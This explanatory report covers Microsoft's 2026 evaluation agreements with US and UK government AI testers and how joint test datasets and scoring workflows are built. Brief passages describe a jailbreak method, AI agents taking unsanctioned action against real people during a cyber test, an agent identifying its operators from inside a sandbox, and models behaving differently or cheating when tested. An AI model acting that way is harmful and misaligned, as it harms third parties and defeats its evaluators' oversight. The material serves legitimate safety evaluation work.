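# Shared Datasets and Evaluation Workflows Between Microsoft and Government AI Testers

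## Microsoft's 2026 agreements with government AI testers

On 5 May 2026 Microsoft announced agreements with two government bodies that test advanced AI models. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. The other is Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their tests, called evaluations, are meant to show what a model can do, what it will do on its own and what a determined user can make it do. Governments worry mainly that models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical or biological weapons.

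Microsoft explained in its announcement that day, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, that it runs many kinds of tests itself, but that tests for national security risks need expertise that only bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI, and the agencies they work with, have. Microsoft has the models and long experience of running AI systems for customers. It also committed to building test materials jointly with CAISI. No other company that signed with CAISI that week is on record as having promised the same.

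### What the parties announced

The American agreement has three parts, and they rest on different sources.

In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, NIST said that CAISI would evaluate models from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI before their public release, continue assessing them afterwards, and do "targeted research". CAISI had by then completed more than 40 such evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards (the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm). Experts from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

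Microsoft described joint work on adversarial assessment, in which testers attack a model to find ways to misuse it and behaviour that its makers did not expect. Microsoft likened this to stress-testing airbags and brakes. CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates it better. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters that this work showed a user could get around Anthropic's safety mechanisms by claiming that human review had already occurred, or by substituting characters. Anthropic then patched the weaknesses.

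Most of what the public knows about the joint datasets also comes from Microsoft, in a single sentence. The company said that it and NIST would develop "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" for assessing safety, security and robustness risks, so that evaluations become more systematic and easier to reproduce. NIST's release, which covers three companies, doesn't mention shared datasets, perhaps because only Microsoft had agreed to them.

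Even that sentence has been read in two ways. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* described datasets and workflows for testing "the company's models". Rozen and Godoy wrote of assessing advanced AI models in general and noted that Microsoft had not specified which. Microsoft's published wording, "advanced AI systems", fits the broader reading better. A dataset for Microsoft's models alone would be a quality check between the company and its examiner, but if CAISI can use the same dataset on every company's models, Microsoft will have helped write a test that its competitors take.

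The British agreement covers research on two subjects, according to UK AISI's short notice, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*. The first is methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities and the safeguards around them. The second is "societal resilience", by which the institute means the study of how chatbots interact with people in sensitive contexts. Neither party gave examples of such contexts. Microsoft's announcement also mentions testing its frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) under both agreements, but UK AISI's notice doesn't list models or commit to testing any particular one.

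Singapore followed on 12 June. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reported that the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, had signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft. The two will jointly develop ways to test AI models, including how safely they operate across different languages, and exchange information on best practices and governance. Singapore was also looking for ways to access frontier models for testing, after Anthropic said in April that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Microsoft had already announced in February that it was working with institutions in India, Japan, Korea and Singapore to extend AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks from the non-profit MLCommons, to more languages and cultural settings.

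### What a dataset and a workflow are

A simple example illustrates the terms in Microsoft's sentence. A test item is a question for the model, such as when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:35 and the journey takes 2 hours and 50 minutes. The answer key contains the correct answer, 17:25. A scorer, which may be a few lines of code, a person or another AI model, compares the model's reply with the key. If the model replies "at 5:25 in the afternoon", a scorer that looks for the characters 17:25 will mark it wrong, but one instructed to accept any correct way of writing the time will mark the same reply right.

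A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. If it has 200 items and the model gets 164 right, the score is 82%. The workflow is the series of steps that produces this score. Someone chooses a version of the model, writes the instructions that go with each question, and decides whether the model may use a calculator and how many attempts it gets. Software sends the questions and collects the replies, the scorer marks them, and a last step averages the marks. Changing any of these steps can change the score even when the model and the questions stay the same.

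When a developer and a government evaluator both hold the items, the key and the scoring instructions, they have a shared dataset, but they may still get different scores unless they also share the workflow. "Framework" is the least precise of Microsoft's three terms. It often means an overall plan for testing that sets out which risks to look for, which tests are relevant to them, and what results should cause alarm. But Microsoft also uses the word for software. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) applies it to PyRIT, a program that automates attacks on a model. A shared framework might therefore be a document or code, and Microsoft has not said which it means.

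Microsoft's own results on one benchmark differ by nearly ten points depending on the scoring rule. The company tested MDASH, its system for finding security flaws in software, on CyberGym, a benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks from 188 software projects. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) reports a score of 96% and clarifies that this counts any input that crashes the program under test, whether or not the flaw behind the crash was already known. The score is 90.4% if the crash must match a flaw on the benchmark's list and the system may submit several candidates. It is 86.3% if the system may submit only one, though Microsoft also filtered out some doubtful crashes for that figure. A government scientist given only the 96% figure would not know which rule produced it.

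### CAISI and UK AISI

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order by President Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI on 3 June 2025, and Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described a shift from regulation towards American competitiveness and foreign threats. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably because an executive order in late September directed federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one.

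The centre has not had the power to make a company submit a model under any of these names. Its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to "establish voluntary agreements" with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A developer can decline, or agree and later lose interest, so the arrangement depends on both sides benefiting. The company gets expert testing and some goodwill in Washington, and the government gets an early look at upcoming models.

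NIST also tasks CAISI with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. CAISI therefore both measures American models and defends the American industry abroad, which bears on how far outsiders should regard it as a neutral evaluator. This dual role need not cast doubt on its measurements, but it is a reason to want its methods made public.

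UK AISI belongs to the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It too began in 2023 with "Safety" in its name and changed the word to "Security" in 2025. It too has no statutory power to demand a model from a developer, so it relies on voluntary cooperation. Its notice on Microsoft uses the phrase "sustained two-way collaboration".

The arrangement may not stay voluntary in the United States. TechRadar reported that a new White House task force had 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, following a meeting where AI leaders signed voluntary commitments on internal evaluations, outside audits and board oversight.

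### Microsoft as developer, seller and supplier

In discussions of testing, a model's developer is the company that trained it. Microsoft is a developer, but it also sells other developers' models and works as a contractor for the governments that do the testing.

Microsoft's own models carry the prefix MAI, for Microsoft AI. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report published in June, describes a reasoning model that the company built from scratch, without distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). The model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them at a time. Microsoft AI called it competitive on many benchmarks with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, a capable model but not the most capable of 2026. IMDA told Lee that Microsoft is not a leading provider of frontier models in the way that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are.

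On 17 November, Microsoft announced a programming model, MAI Code 2, and a new cybersecurity model. It will offer the cybersecurity model to a limited group of customers, according to Reuters' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity*. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* reported that Microsoft is also working on a general-purpose frontier model and will license its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, to customers who want to adapt them. Licensing the weights complicates pre-release testing because a customer may alter the model after evaluators have tested it.

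Microsoft offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud platform, alongside its own. It also combines its own and OpenAI's models in MDASH. Suleyman and Gallot wrote that the company's small model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, can handle up to 90% of the tasks there, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 takes the 10% that are exceptionally hard. The 96% score is for both models working together with the software that coordinates them. On ExploitGym, a different benchmark that tests whether a model can write working attacks, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash alone scored zero in all three categories. An agreement to test "Microsoft's frontier models" could cover the small model, the whole system or neither, and what CAISI learns would depend on which.

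Microsoft also sells to the US government. Phillips (2026), in *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government*, announced in September that MDASH would be available in Microsoft's cloud for US government customers. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, reported that selected agencies and partners could try it in preview. One US government office may therefore be testing models that another is considering buying.

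These roles let Microsoft contribute knowledge of failures that a laboratory does not see, because it runs many developers' models for many customers. They also give it a commercial interest in which abilities a test rewards and how it scores them. Nothing public suggests that Microsoft has steered the joint work to suit its products, but an evaluator would still be wise to have someone outside Microsoft review the test items.

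### Microsoft's own testing framework

Microsoft had a procedure for dangerous capabilities before it signed with CAISI. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2025, and the company revised it in February 2026. The framework grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI labs made in May 2024. It covers five capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people.

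Microsoft first uses benchmarks to test its most advanced models for general abilities, such as scientific and mathematical reasoning, planning and tool use, and advanced software engineering, that it regards as precursors to those five dangerous capabilities. It runs these tests during pre-training (the first and largest stage of training), at the end of pre-training, after the later stages, and before deployment, then at least every six months. It also tests another company's model if it retrains that model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

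To enter the suite, a benchmark must measure an advanced ability, have enough questions to even out the randomness in a model's replies, and still be hard, which Microsoft takes to mean that the best models typically score below 70%. The last condition rules out many familiar tests. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition, so that benchmark is no longer useful for comparing strong models. Microsoft has to keep replacing its benchmarks as models improve, and new tests built with people who know the risks would clearly help.

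If the screen suggests frontier capability, the model gets a deeper assessment. Testers attack the model and measure the dangerous capability directly. They also try to bring out its best performance, a process called elicitation, using better prompts, tools, several copies working together or further training. They aim to match the resources a real attacker would have. Microsoft then weighs the results alongside factors outside the model, such as what anyone can already get online, and rates each capability low, medium, high or critical.

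The ratings depend on uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what that person could do without it. For weapons, a model is rated "high" if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat, or to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with a science or engineering education, working on a known one. If a model is rated "high" or "critical", Microsoft must apply further protections and bring the rating down to medium or low before release. If Microsoft cannot do so, it commits to pausing.

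A model's mathematics score is only indirect evidence of how much it would help a would-be poisoner. Microsoft acknowledges this by saying it intends to move the screen towards direct tests of dangerous capabilities as evaluations mature. It has not yet set thresholds for loss of control and manipulation, and it describes its methods for these as still under research. Joint work with government scientists could help most in those areas, because the framework already includes a place for measurements there but Microsoft has not settled on which to use.

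The framework also provides for outside evaluators. They may test the model through an API, which lets them send it questions without seeing its inner workings, or they may only review tests that Microsoft has already carried out. Reviewers can find flaws in those tests but cannot discover how the model behaves in situations the tests didn't cover. Microsoft staff who are independent of the model's development team decide whether to bring in outsiders, who must have the right expertise and meet security standards. This keeps the choice away from the people with the most reason to want a good result, but it is still made within Microsoft. Company executives or their delegates decide whether to release the model. No government body has a vote at any stage, and the document does not mention CAISI.

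### What is not public

Neither Microsoft nor CAISI has published the text of their agreement, so its legal form, its duration and any rules on who may publish results are unknown. Microsoft has not named the models the agreement covers, or said whether they include the OpenAI and Anthropic models it hosts. The datasets have not been publicly described, so their subject, size and contents are unknown, as is who will keep them. It is also unclear which earlier partnerships preceded the agreement. NIST said that the May agreements built on "previously announced partnerships", now renegotiated. Reuters pointed to CAISI's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, while Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* took the phrase to mean earlier partnerships with those three companies.

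Microsoft promised in May to share what it learned. Nearly seven months later, on 24 November 2026, NIST's page for the centre listed no dataset, workflow or paper produced with Microsoft. It did list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and a research post on models that cheat in evaluations. The page shows only a handful of items, so it is weak evidence that there is no joint work, and a joint publication may exist elsewhere. Slow progress would not be surprising, since test material about weapons or cyberattacks takes time to write and some of it would never be fit to publish.

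Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card*, which describes what the model is for and how it performed, names no government tester, and neither does Microsoft's sales page, *MAI-Thinking-1*. The card refers readers to the technical report for safety evaluations. That report has a section on independent red teaming (attacks on the model by outsiders to find its weaknesses), so the card alone does not show whether a government body took part.

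The card for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is more detailed. It is also the card most likely to mention CAISI, since Microsoft built the model for cybersecurity and released it on 27 July, less than three months after the agreement. Microsoft AI describes a four-part assessment. The company's AI Red Team, which attacks its models to find weaknesses, ran benchmarks on malware, vulnerability discovery and attack development, using machines cut off from the internet. An automated system then tried to get the model to ignore its safeguards, drawing on more than a million multi-turn conversations. Microsoft's security experts tested the model by hand in realistic situations. Finally, "an independent third party" assessed the model and reported no findings of critical severity. Microsoft does not name the third party, so a reader cannot tell whether it was a consultancy, a university or a government laboratory.

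## How a company and a government build a test dataset together

The closest public parallel to what Microsoft and CAISI have promised is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. Scale is a San Francisco company that builds tests for AI models, and DualChem is the first benchmark from its research partnership with CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), they announced the partnership in February 2025, about twenty months before DualChem's release. At the same pace, Microsoft and CAISI would release their first dataset around the start of 2028.

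The name refers to dual-use knowledge, which can serve good or harmful ends. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, gave the example of a question about synthesising a protein, where the same process might yield a useful or dangerous material. The questions cover areas including molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management.

Scale sells evaluation services and did not develop the models it tested, whereas Microsoft would be helping to write questions that its own models will later answer. DualChem therefore shows how two partners can divide the work, but not how they would handle that conflict of interest. Scale has a different interest. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could easily build more such tests in any area the government cares about.

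### Choosing the harm and the capability

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, advises designers of a test of danger to begin with the harmful outcome and the level at which it starts to count. "Chemistry," for example, is too broad a starting point. The designers should then say who might cause the outcome, what tools that person already has, which obstacle the model would remove, and what would change as a result, such as the speed or scale of an attack or the expertise it requires.

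Choosing which kind of user to consider matters as much as choosing which harm to test for. A clear explanation of a standard laboratory technique could help a beginner a great deal, but a professional chemist would already know it, so the same reply may be worrying in one test and harmless in another. Scale had a novice in mind for DualChem.

Fenkell said that Scale had asked which area of national security to begin with, and CAISI chose chemistry. It seems right for the government to make that choice. NIST (2026) noted in slides for a March webinar that CAISI develops its national security tests with other federal agencies. Security agencies are likely to know which groups have tried to make weapons and where they failed, and some of that knowledge is classified. A company knows what people ask its models, and its red team knows which disguises get a harmful request past the safeguards.

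A company working alone would tend to choose harms that it can easily picture or that its safeguards already handle. Government scientists working alone might build the test around old plots and miss how people now use chatbots. Even when the two work together, secrecy may prevent an official from telling the company's engineers why they should test something, so the engineers are unlikely to notice if the specification is wrong.

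Next the partners decide which capability would contribute to the harm. Psychologists use "construct" for something that a test is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. NIST has complained that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. CAISI's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, is meant to correct this. In *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*, Smith (2026) reported that the draft recommends that evaluators first write down the construct and how they will use the result. The advice is still provisional, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices in this field are only beginning to emerge.

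DualChem concerns at least two constructs, the ability to answer chemistry questions correctly and the ability to recognise possible misuse and hold back. A legitimate chemist would welcome a high accuracy score, while a security official might find it alarming, so it makes little sense to combine accuracy and restraint into a single score.

A total score can hide large differences between types of problems, as a benchmark that OpenAI built on its own shows. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, a set of 99 problems about the chemistry of medicines. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 83.3% of the available credit. According to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026), the model earned 95.4% for reconstructing molecular structures, but only about half the credit for selecting compounds and predicting their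 numerical properties. With a different mix of problems, the same model would have had a very different total.

If a company defines the capability alone, it may choose whatever its software can score easily. Government scientists may instead name something too broad for any single question to test, such as "assistance with a chemical attack".

### Writing the questions

Testing a model only with openly dangerous requests can miss misuse, because a person with bad intentions has little reason to be so direct, and a model that refuses the blunt request may answer an innocent-sounding version of it. Scale's materials describe earlier benchmarks as focused on explicit harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of misuse risks across twelve scientific disciplines, grew out of a similar complaint that earlier benchmarks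 tested recall of facts and had little to do with how someone would actually misuse a model.

Ambiguous questions take more work because the writer has to keep the innocent purpose plausible, and an expert must later judge how serious it would be if the purpose were not innocent.

A question is also of little use if a search engine can answer it, because a correct reply is then not evidence of uplift. *ChemInsight* (2026), a general chemistry benchmark, specified that its 203 main questions should challenge chemistry majors at leading universities and that the answers should not be directly retrievable from search engines or professional databases. A separate group of simpler questions tests single skills, such as recognising a molecular structure. When a model fails a complex question, its results on the simpler ones help explain why.

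Companies can contribute unpublished material. onepot AI, which is building a facility to make small molecules, argued in *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) that an ideal chemistry benchmark would include private experimental data, since public databases can leak into a model's training. Models did relatively well on the benchmark's general chemistry questions. They did much worse at predicting reaction outcomes, where they generally trailed a simple baseline, and they did no better than chance at selecting catalysts. General questions alone would have overstated the models' ability in chemistry. Microsoft's equivalent of private laboratory data might be its records of attacks on its own software and of requests that got past its safeguards.

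MedChemBench shows the problems a developer can face when it builds a test alone. OpenAI drew the problems from 117 papers and patents, and it cannot rule out that its models had already seen them. Scale kept the DualChem questions private so that no model would have seen them. OpenAI also reported results only for its own models, eleven in all. Outsiders would find it easier to trust a dataset that someone else had helped to write, though nothing suggests that OpenAI designed the test to favour its models. Government scientists working alone would more likely run short of engineers and time. They might also write tidy examination questions, whereas real users send half-finished, badly spelled requests that leave out important details.

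### Checking the questions and writing the answer key

Someone other than the writer then has to check each question. One example is WMDP-Chem, a public set of multiple-choice questions that serves as a stand-in for hazardous chemical knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked its questions, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer used the set to assess its own model. Using different organisations is a sensible precaution, because colleagues often learned the same things from the same people and can overlook the same mistake. A joint project can do this with little extra effort, since each side can supply a reviewer.

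For DualChem, experts curated the questions and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. A doctorate in chemistry qualifies someone to judge whether a question has exactly one right answer, but not necessarily whether the answer would matter to an attacker or whether the question reveals something that should stay secret. Government specialists are better placed to judge that, so they can keep out questions that are correct but irrelevant to the threat. The company's reviewers can catch questions that make sense only to someone who already knows the threat.

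The answer key comes next, and the form of the answers determines how much judgement the marking will need. Scale AI has published its method for another benchmark, *SciPredict*, which shows the usual choices. *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict the results of real experiments. In some questions, the model picks from three or four options. In others, it gives a number, which counts as correct if it falls within a range that experts have set. In the rest, it writes a prediction with an explanation, and another AI model marks this against a rubric, which is a list of points that experts expect a good answer to contain.

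A rubric for the question of why salt melts ice on a road might give one point for stating that salt lowers the freezing point of water, and another for explaining that dissolved salt makes it harder for ice crystals to form. A fluent answer about salt "warming the road" would get no points if the judge knows some chemistry. *SciHazard* raises the concern that automatic judges lack expertise in difficult scientific material and rely on superficial features of the text instead. Such a judge could make a model look more dangerous than it is by passing a confident reply that would fail in a laboratory, or safer than it is by failing a correct reply in unfamiliar wording.

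In a test of danger, an answer that gets nine steps out of ten right may deserve no credit if real attempts fail at the tenth step, though it would earn most of the marks in an ordinary exam. Government specialists are more likely to know where real attempts fail, and a company's engineers are more likely to know how to write a rubric that a judge model will apply consistently to thousands of replies. If the engineers decide alone how much each step counts, the score will measure how complete an answer is, which may be a poor guide to how useful it is to an attacker.

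Scale may have used methods like SciPredict's for DualChem, but FedScoop reported the accuracy figures without the scoring rule, so a score of 50% could mean that half the answers were fully correct or that the model earned half the available marks.

### Trying the questions out and removing faulty ones

The makers of a test dataset should try it on people before relying on it. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark on explaining chemical findings, eight chemists answered 600 of the multiple-choice questions without seeing the scientific papers behind them. At least five of the eight chose the official answer on 94% of the questions, and it was the most popular choice on 99.7%. This agreement suggests that the answer key is mostly right, even though the chemists averaged only 73.3%.

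If a question had a second answer that was just as good, the chemists who missed the official one would tend to agree on the alternative. But on 321 of the 414 questions that two or three chemists got wrong, they picked different wrong answers. This suggests that most of the errors came from gaps in each chemist's knowledge. One chemist scored 94.1% on questions from his own field.

A trial on models answers another question, namely whether the items can tell a strong model from a weak one. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, studied this with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of the test-taker and the properties of each question together. In a common version of the theory, a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

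P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates test-takers just above that difficulty from those just below. Suppose that two models have abilities 0 and 1, and that a is 1.5. On a question of difficulty 0, the weaker model has a 50% chance and the stronger one about 82%. On a question of difficulty −3, their chances are 98.9% and 99.8%, so the question barely distinguishes them.

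Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative, although a harder group still distinguishes between models. Deleting the easy questions is fine if the only goal is to rank models, but it could be a mistake for safety work. A question that every model answers correctly may describe help that every model can now give to an attacker, and it would be better to record that than to drop the question.

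DualChem may not stay hard for long. The best models already score about 67% on it, just under the 70% limit in Microsoft's framework. On MedChemBench, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 58.2% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 84.5% with GPT-6.2 Astra.

The partners must remove faulty questions, but a developer could abuse this process. It benefits whenever they delete a question that its model fails, and a motivated reader can find a flaw in almost any question. A government team working alone might make innocent mistakes, such as keeping a question that models fail only because a diagram didn't load. The partners can guard against both problems by agreeing on the grounds for removal before anyone sees the scores, and by requiring both sides to approve every deletion.

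### Documenting the set

Finally, the partners write down what the dataset is for, who wrote and checked the questions, which questions they removed and why, and which version each score refers to. *Beam Model Technical Report* specifies a fixed version of WMDP-Chem so that every model in its comparison answers the same questions.

Good documentation also states a test's limits. Infobae reported that OpenAI warned that MedChemBench results do not establish whether a model can discover new medicines or improve decisions in a laboratory. Each answer was a single attempt, without tools, feedback or new experiments. A company might be tempted to leave out limits that make its product look worse, while a government office might classify so much that outsiders could not interpret the score. For a joint dataset about weapons, the partners may need a public document and a restricted one that explains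 why each question is included.

NIST has drafted a more general procedure of this kind, NIST AI 200-2. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft in August and invited comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows a four-stage method to design its own assessment. The AI system then goes through a series of Events and Tools, which produce data on Blocks, NIST's term for units tied to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

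Corporate Compliance Insights, a publication for compliance staff, calls the opening stages "articulate and organize" and "define and construct". In its account, the organisation settles its objectives before deciding what to measure, how to measure it and what the resulting evidence means.

Choosing the harm and actor corresponds to the opening stage, and defining the capability and writing the questions correspond to "define and construct". Performing the measurements and interpreting the evidence involve using the dataset rather than making it. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) described the framework as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests, but a dataset that CAISI can use on many companies' models has to be closer to a one-size-fits-all test. NIST's method also starts from one organisation's objectives, whereas Microsoft and CAISI have two sets to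 reconcile, because the company wants to know whether it can release a model and the government wants to know whether the country faces a new threat.

### What DualChem found

Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally right on about 50% of the questions, and the best reached roughly 67%.

The models' assessments of how serious the questions' dual-use risk was differed significantly from experts' ratings. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it answered in most cases. Sehwag called this the most surprising result. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low than when the reverse was true, but they found no such relationship.

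DualChem suggests that a model may recognise a dual-use question and answer it anyway, so a developer that tests only for recognition might wrongly conclude that its safeguards work. Answering isn't always a fault, because most people who ask how to synthesise a protein have good reasons, and a model that refused every question with a conceivable misuse would be useless to chemists. The more serious finding is that refusals did not follow the balance of risk and benefit, so users lose useful answers without gaining much protection.

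The finding also depends on who estimates the risks and benefits. Company chemists know what a legitimate customer would lose if the model refused, and government specialists know what an attacker would gain if it answered. Ratings from only one group would make the models' behaviour look too cautious or too careless, which is probably the best argument for building such a dataset jointly.

### Whether a score says anything about danger

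A model that scores 80% on DualChem is not necessarily more dangerous than one that scores 50%. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. A test can be precise and repeatable without having construct validity, just as a bathroom scale gives consistent readings that are poor evidence of how fast someone can run.

Basing a claim about danger on a DualChem score first requires assuming that the 600 questions represent others like them. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, reported that NIST now separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a wider population of similar ones, and warns that the two may differ. The claim also assumes that a model that can answer questions can help with laboratory work. *onepot-Bench 0* makes the weaker claim that doing well on its general questions is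 probably necessary for making real decisions in chemistry, but isn't sufficient. The model must also be willing to help, and *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that WMDP-Chem doesn't assess whether a model would give hazardous assistance in an interactive setting. Even then, an attacker needs materials, money, manual skill and luck, which a set of questions cannot measure.

A low score on a question set is still reassuring if knowledge is necessary for harm and the model really lacks it, even though a high score proves little. Evaluators can also use the questions to decide which models to examine more closely, as Microsoft already does with general benchmarks. But a model that has the knowledge may score badly because it refused to answer or because the testers gave it poor instructions, and a determined user might get much more out of it. Interpreting DualChem's 50% therefore requires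 knowing whether refusals counted as wrong answers.

Test makers can collect evidence that a test is valid by checking whether professional chemists outscore students, and whether specialists who have not seen the results agree that the hardest questions correspond to real obstacles. Ellison and colleagues found that models' recent gains in dual-use biology came mostly on difficult tasks that are theoretically relevant to real-world risk. Those gains would be worrying if the tasks do reflect that risk, and the surest way to find out is to watch people use the models.

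### Studying people with and without a model

In an uplift study, researchers give the same task to people who have a model and people who don't, and compare how well they do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems that they could solve at a computer, without a laboratory. One group had language models and the other had only internet search. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Scale AI ran the study with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley.

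Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those without one (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the benchmarks also had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with a model beat the experts on three of them.

*Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy was 5% without a model and 17% with one. Even the assisted novices therefore got about five in six answers wrong. (The ratio of those rounded figures is only 3.4, so the published 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical adjustment.) An official could easily draw the wrong conclusion from either the ratio or the 17% alone, because the model made a large difference but a novice using it would still usually fail.

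The study also found that models alone often did better than novices using them, because the novices were not getting the best out of the models. A question set may therefore overstate what a beginner can achieve today, though it could be a fair guide to what a more skilled user would achieve. Despite safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dual use, which fits DualChem's finding that models usually answer.

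Sehwag said her team wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. But the DualChem results that Scale has described are scores for models. They show what a model can offer, and readers can only infer how much of that a novice could use.

NIST covers the two methods in separate documents. Smith reported that its draft on automated benchmarks describes them as less effective for evaluations in which a human takes part. On 24 November 2026, NIST released another draft, SP 2400-801, on evaluating uplift, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is short for Super Intelligence). NIST will take comments until 22 February 2027, so Microsoft and CAISI may have to design their first tests before the guidance is final.

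Uplift studies are slow and expensive. They need volunteers who will spend hours on difficult tasks, and companies have often released newer models by the time researchers have analysed the results. Rerunning a question set on each new model costs little. It would make sense for Microsoft and CAISI to use their questions on every model and occasionally run an uplift study on a few, to check whether higher-scoring models give people more help. If they don't, the partners should rewrite the questions.

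## How an evaluation workflow turns a model into a score

Each decision testers make when they put a dataset's questions to a model can change the score. Staff at UK AISI described one evaluation process in unusual detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five difficult benchmarks, and varied how much work the models could do while keeping most other conditions the same. One of the benchmarks, TerminalBench, requires a model to complete jobs on a computer by typing commands.

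### Running the model

The evaluator first specifies which version of a model to test, because a product name isn't enough to identify it. Anthropic gave UK AISI two checkpoints (versions saved at different times) of its Mythos Preview model. The newer one became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish, so readers of a "Mythos Preview" score need to know which checkpoint was tested. Settings can also affect the score. McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at a high level of reasoning effort and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) each time the software called the model.

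Next they loaded the tasks. For each benchmark, they fixed a list of up to 100 tasks and used it in every run. The limit kept the cost down, but they warned against comparing their scores directly with published ones, because they had used only some of the tasks and much larger budgets.

The model then needs instructions and tools. Software called a scaffold supplies them and passes messages back and forth. On TerminalBench, the scaffold let the model run shell commands and Python programs. The model repeatedly reasoned about what to do, used a tool and read the result. A long job produces more text than a model can process at once, so when the record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary the model had written. A model that wrote poor summaries could lose track of its work and score badly even if it could program well.

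The evaluation has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop the model's actions from affecting anything outside. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action aimed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It has since changed its security and says more work remains. A sandbox can also reveal information to the model inside it. In April, the institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw in one, and the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the operators despite the engineers' precautions. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently.

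The sandbox also affects the score. If one laboratory's sandbox has internet access and another's does not, a model may look up an answer in the first and have to work it out in the second. A missing software package can make a task impossible.

Finally, the evaluator sets limits. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 10 million tokens for each attempt at a TerminalBench task. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though the software stopped the run if another AI model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. If a single call to the model took more than 90 minutes, the researchers ran the attempt again. Counting those attempts as failures would have lowered the model's score, perhaps because of a slow server.

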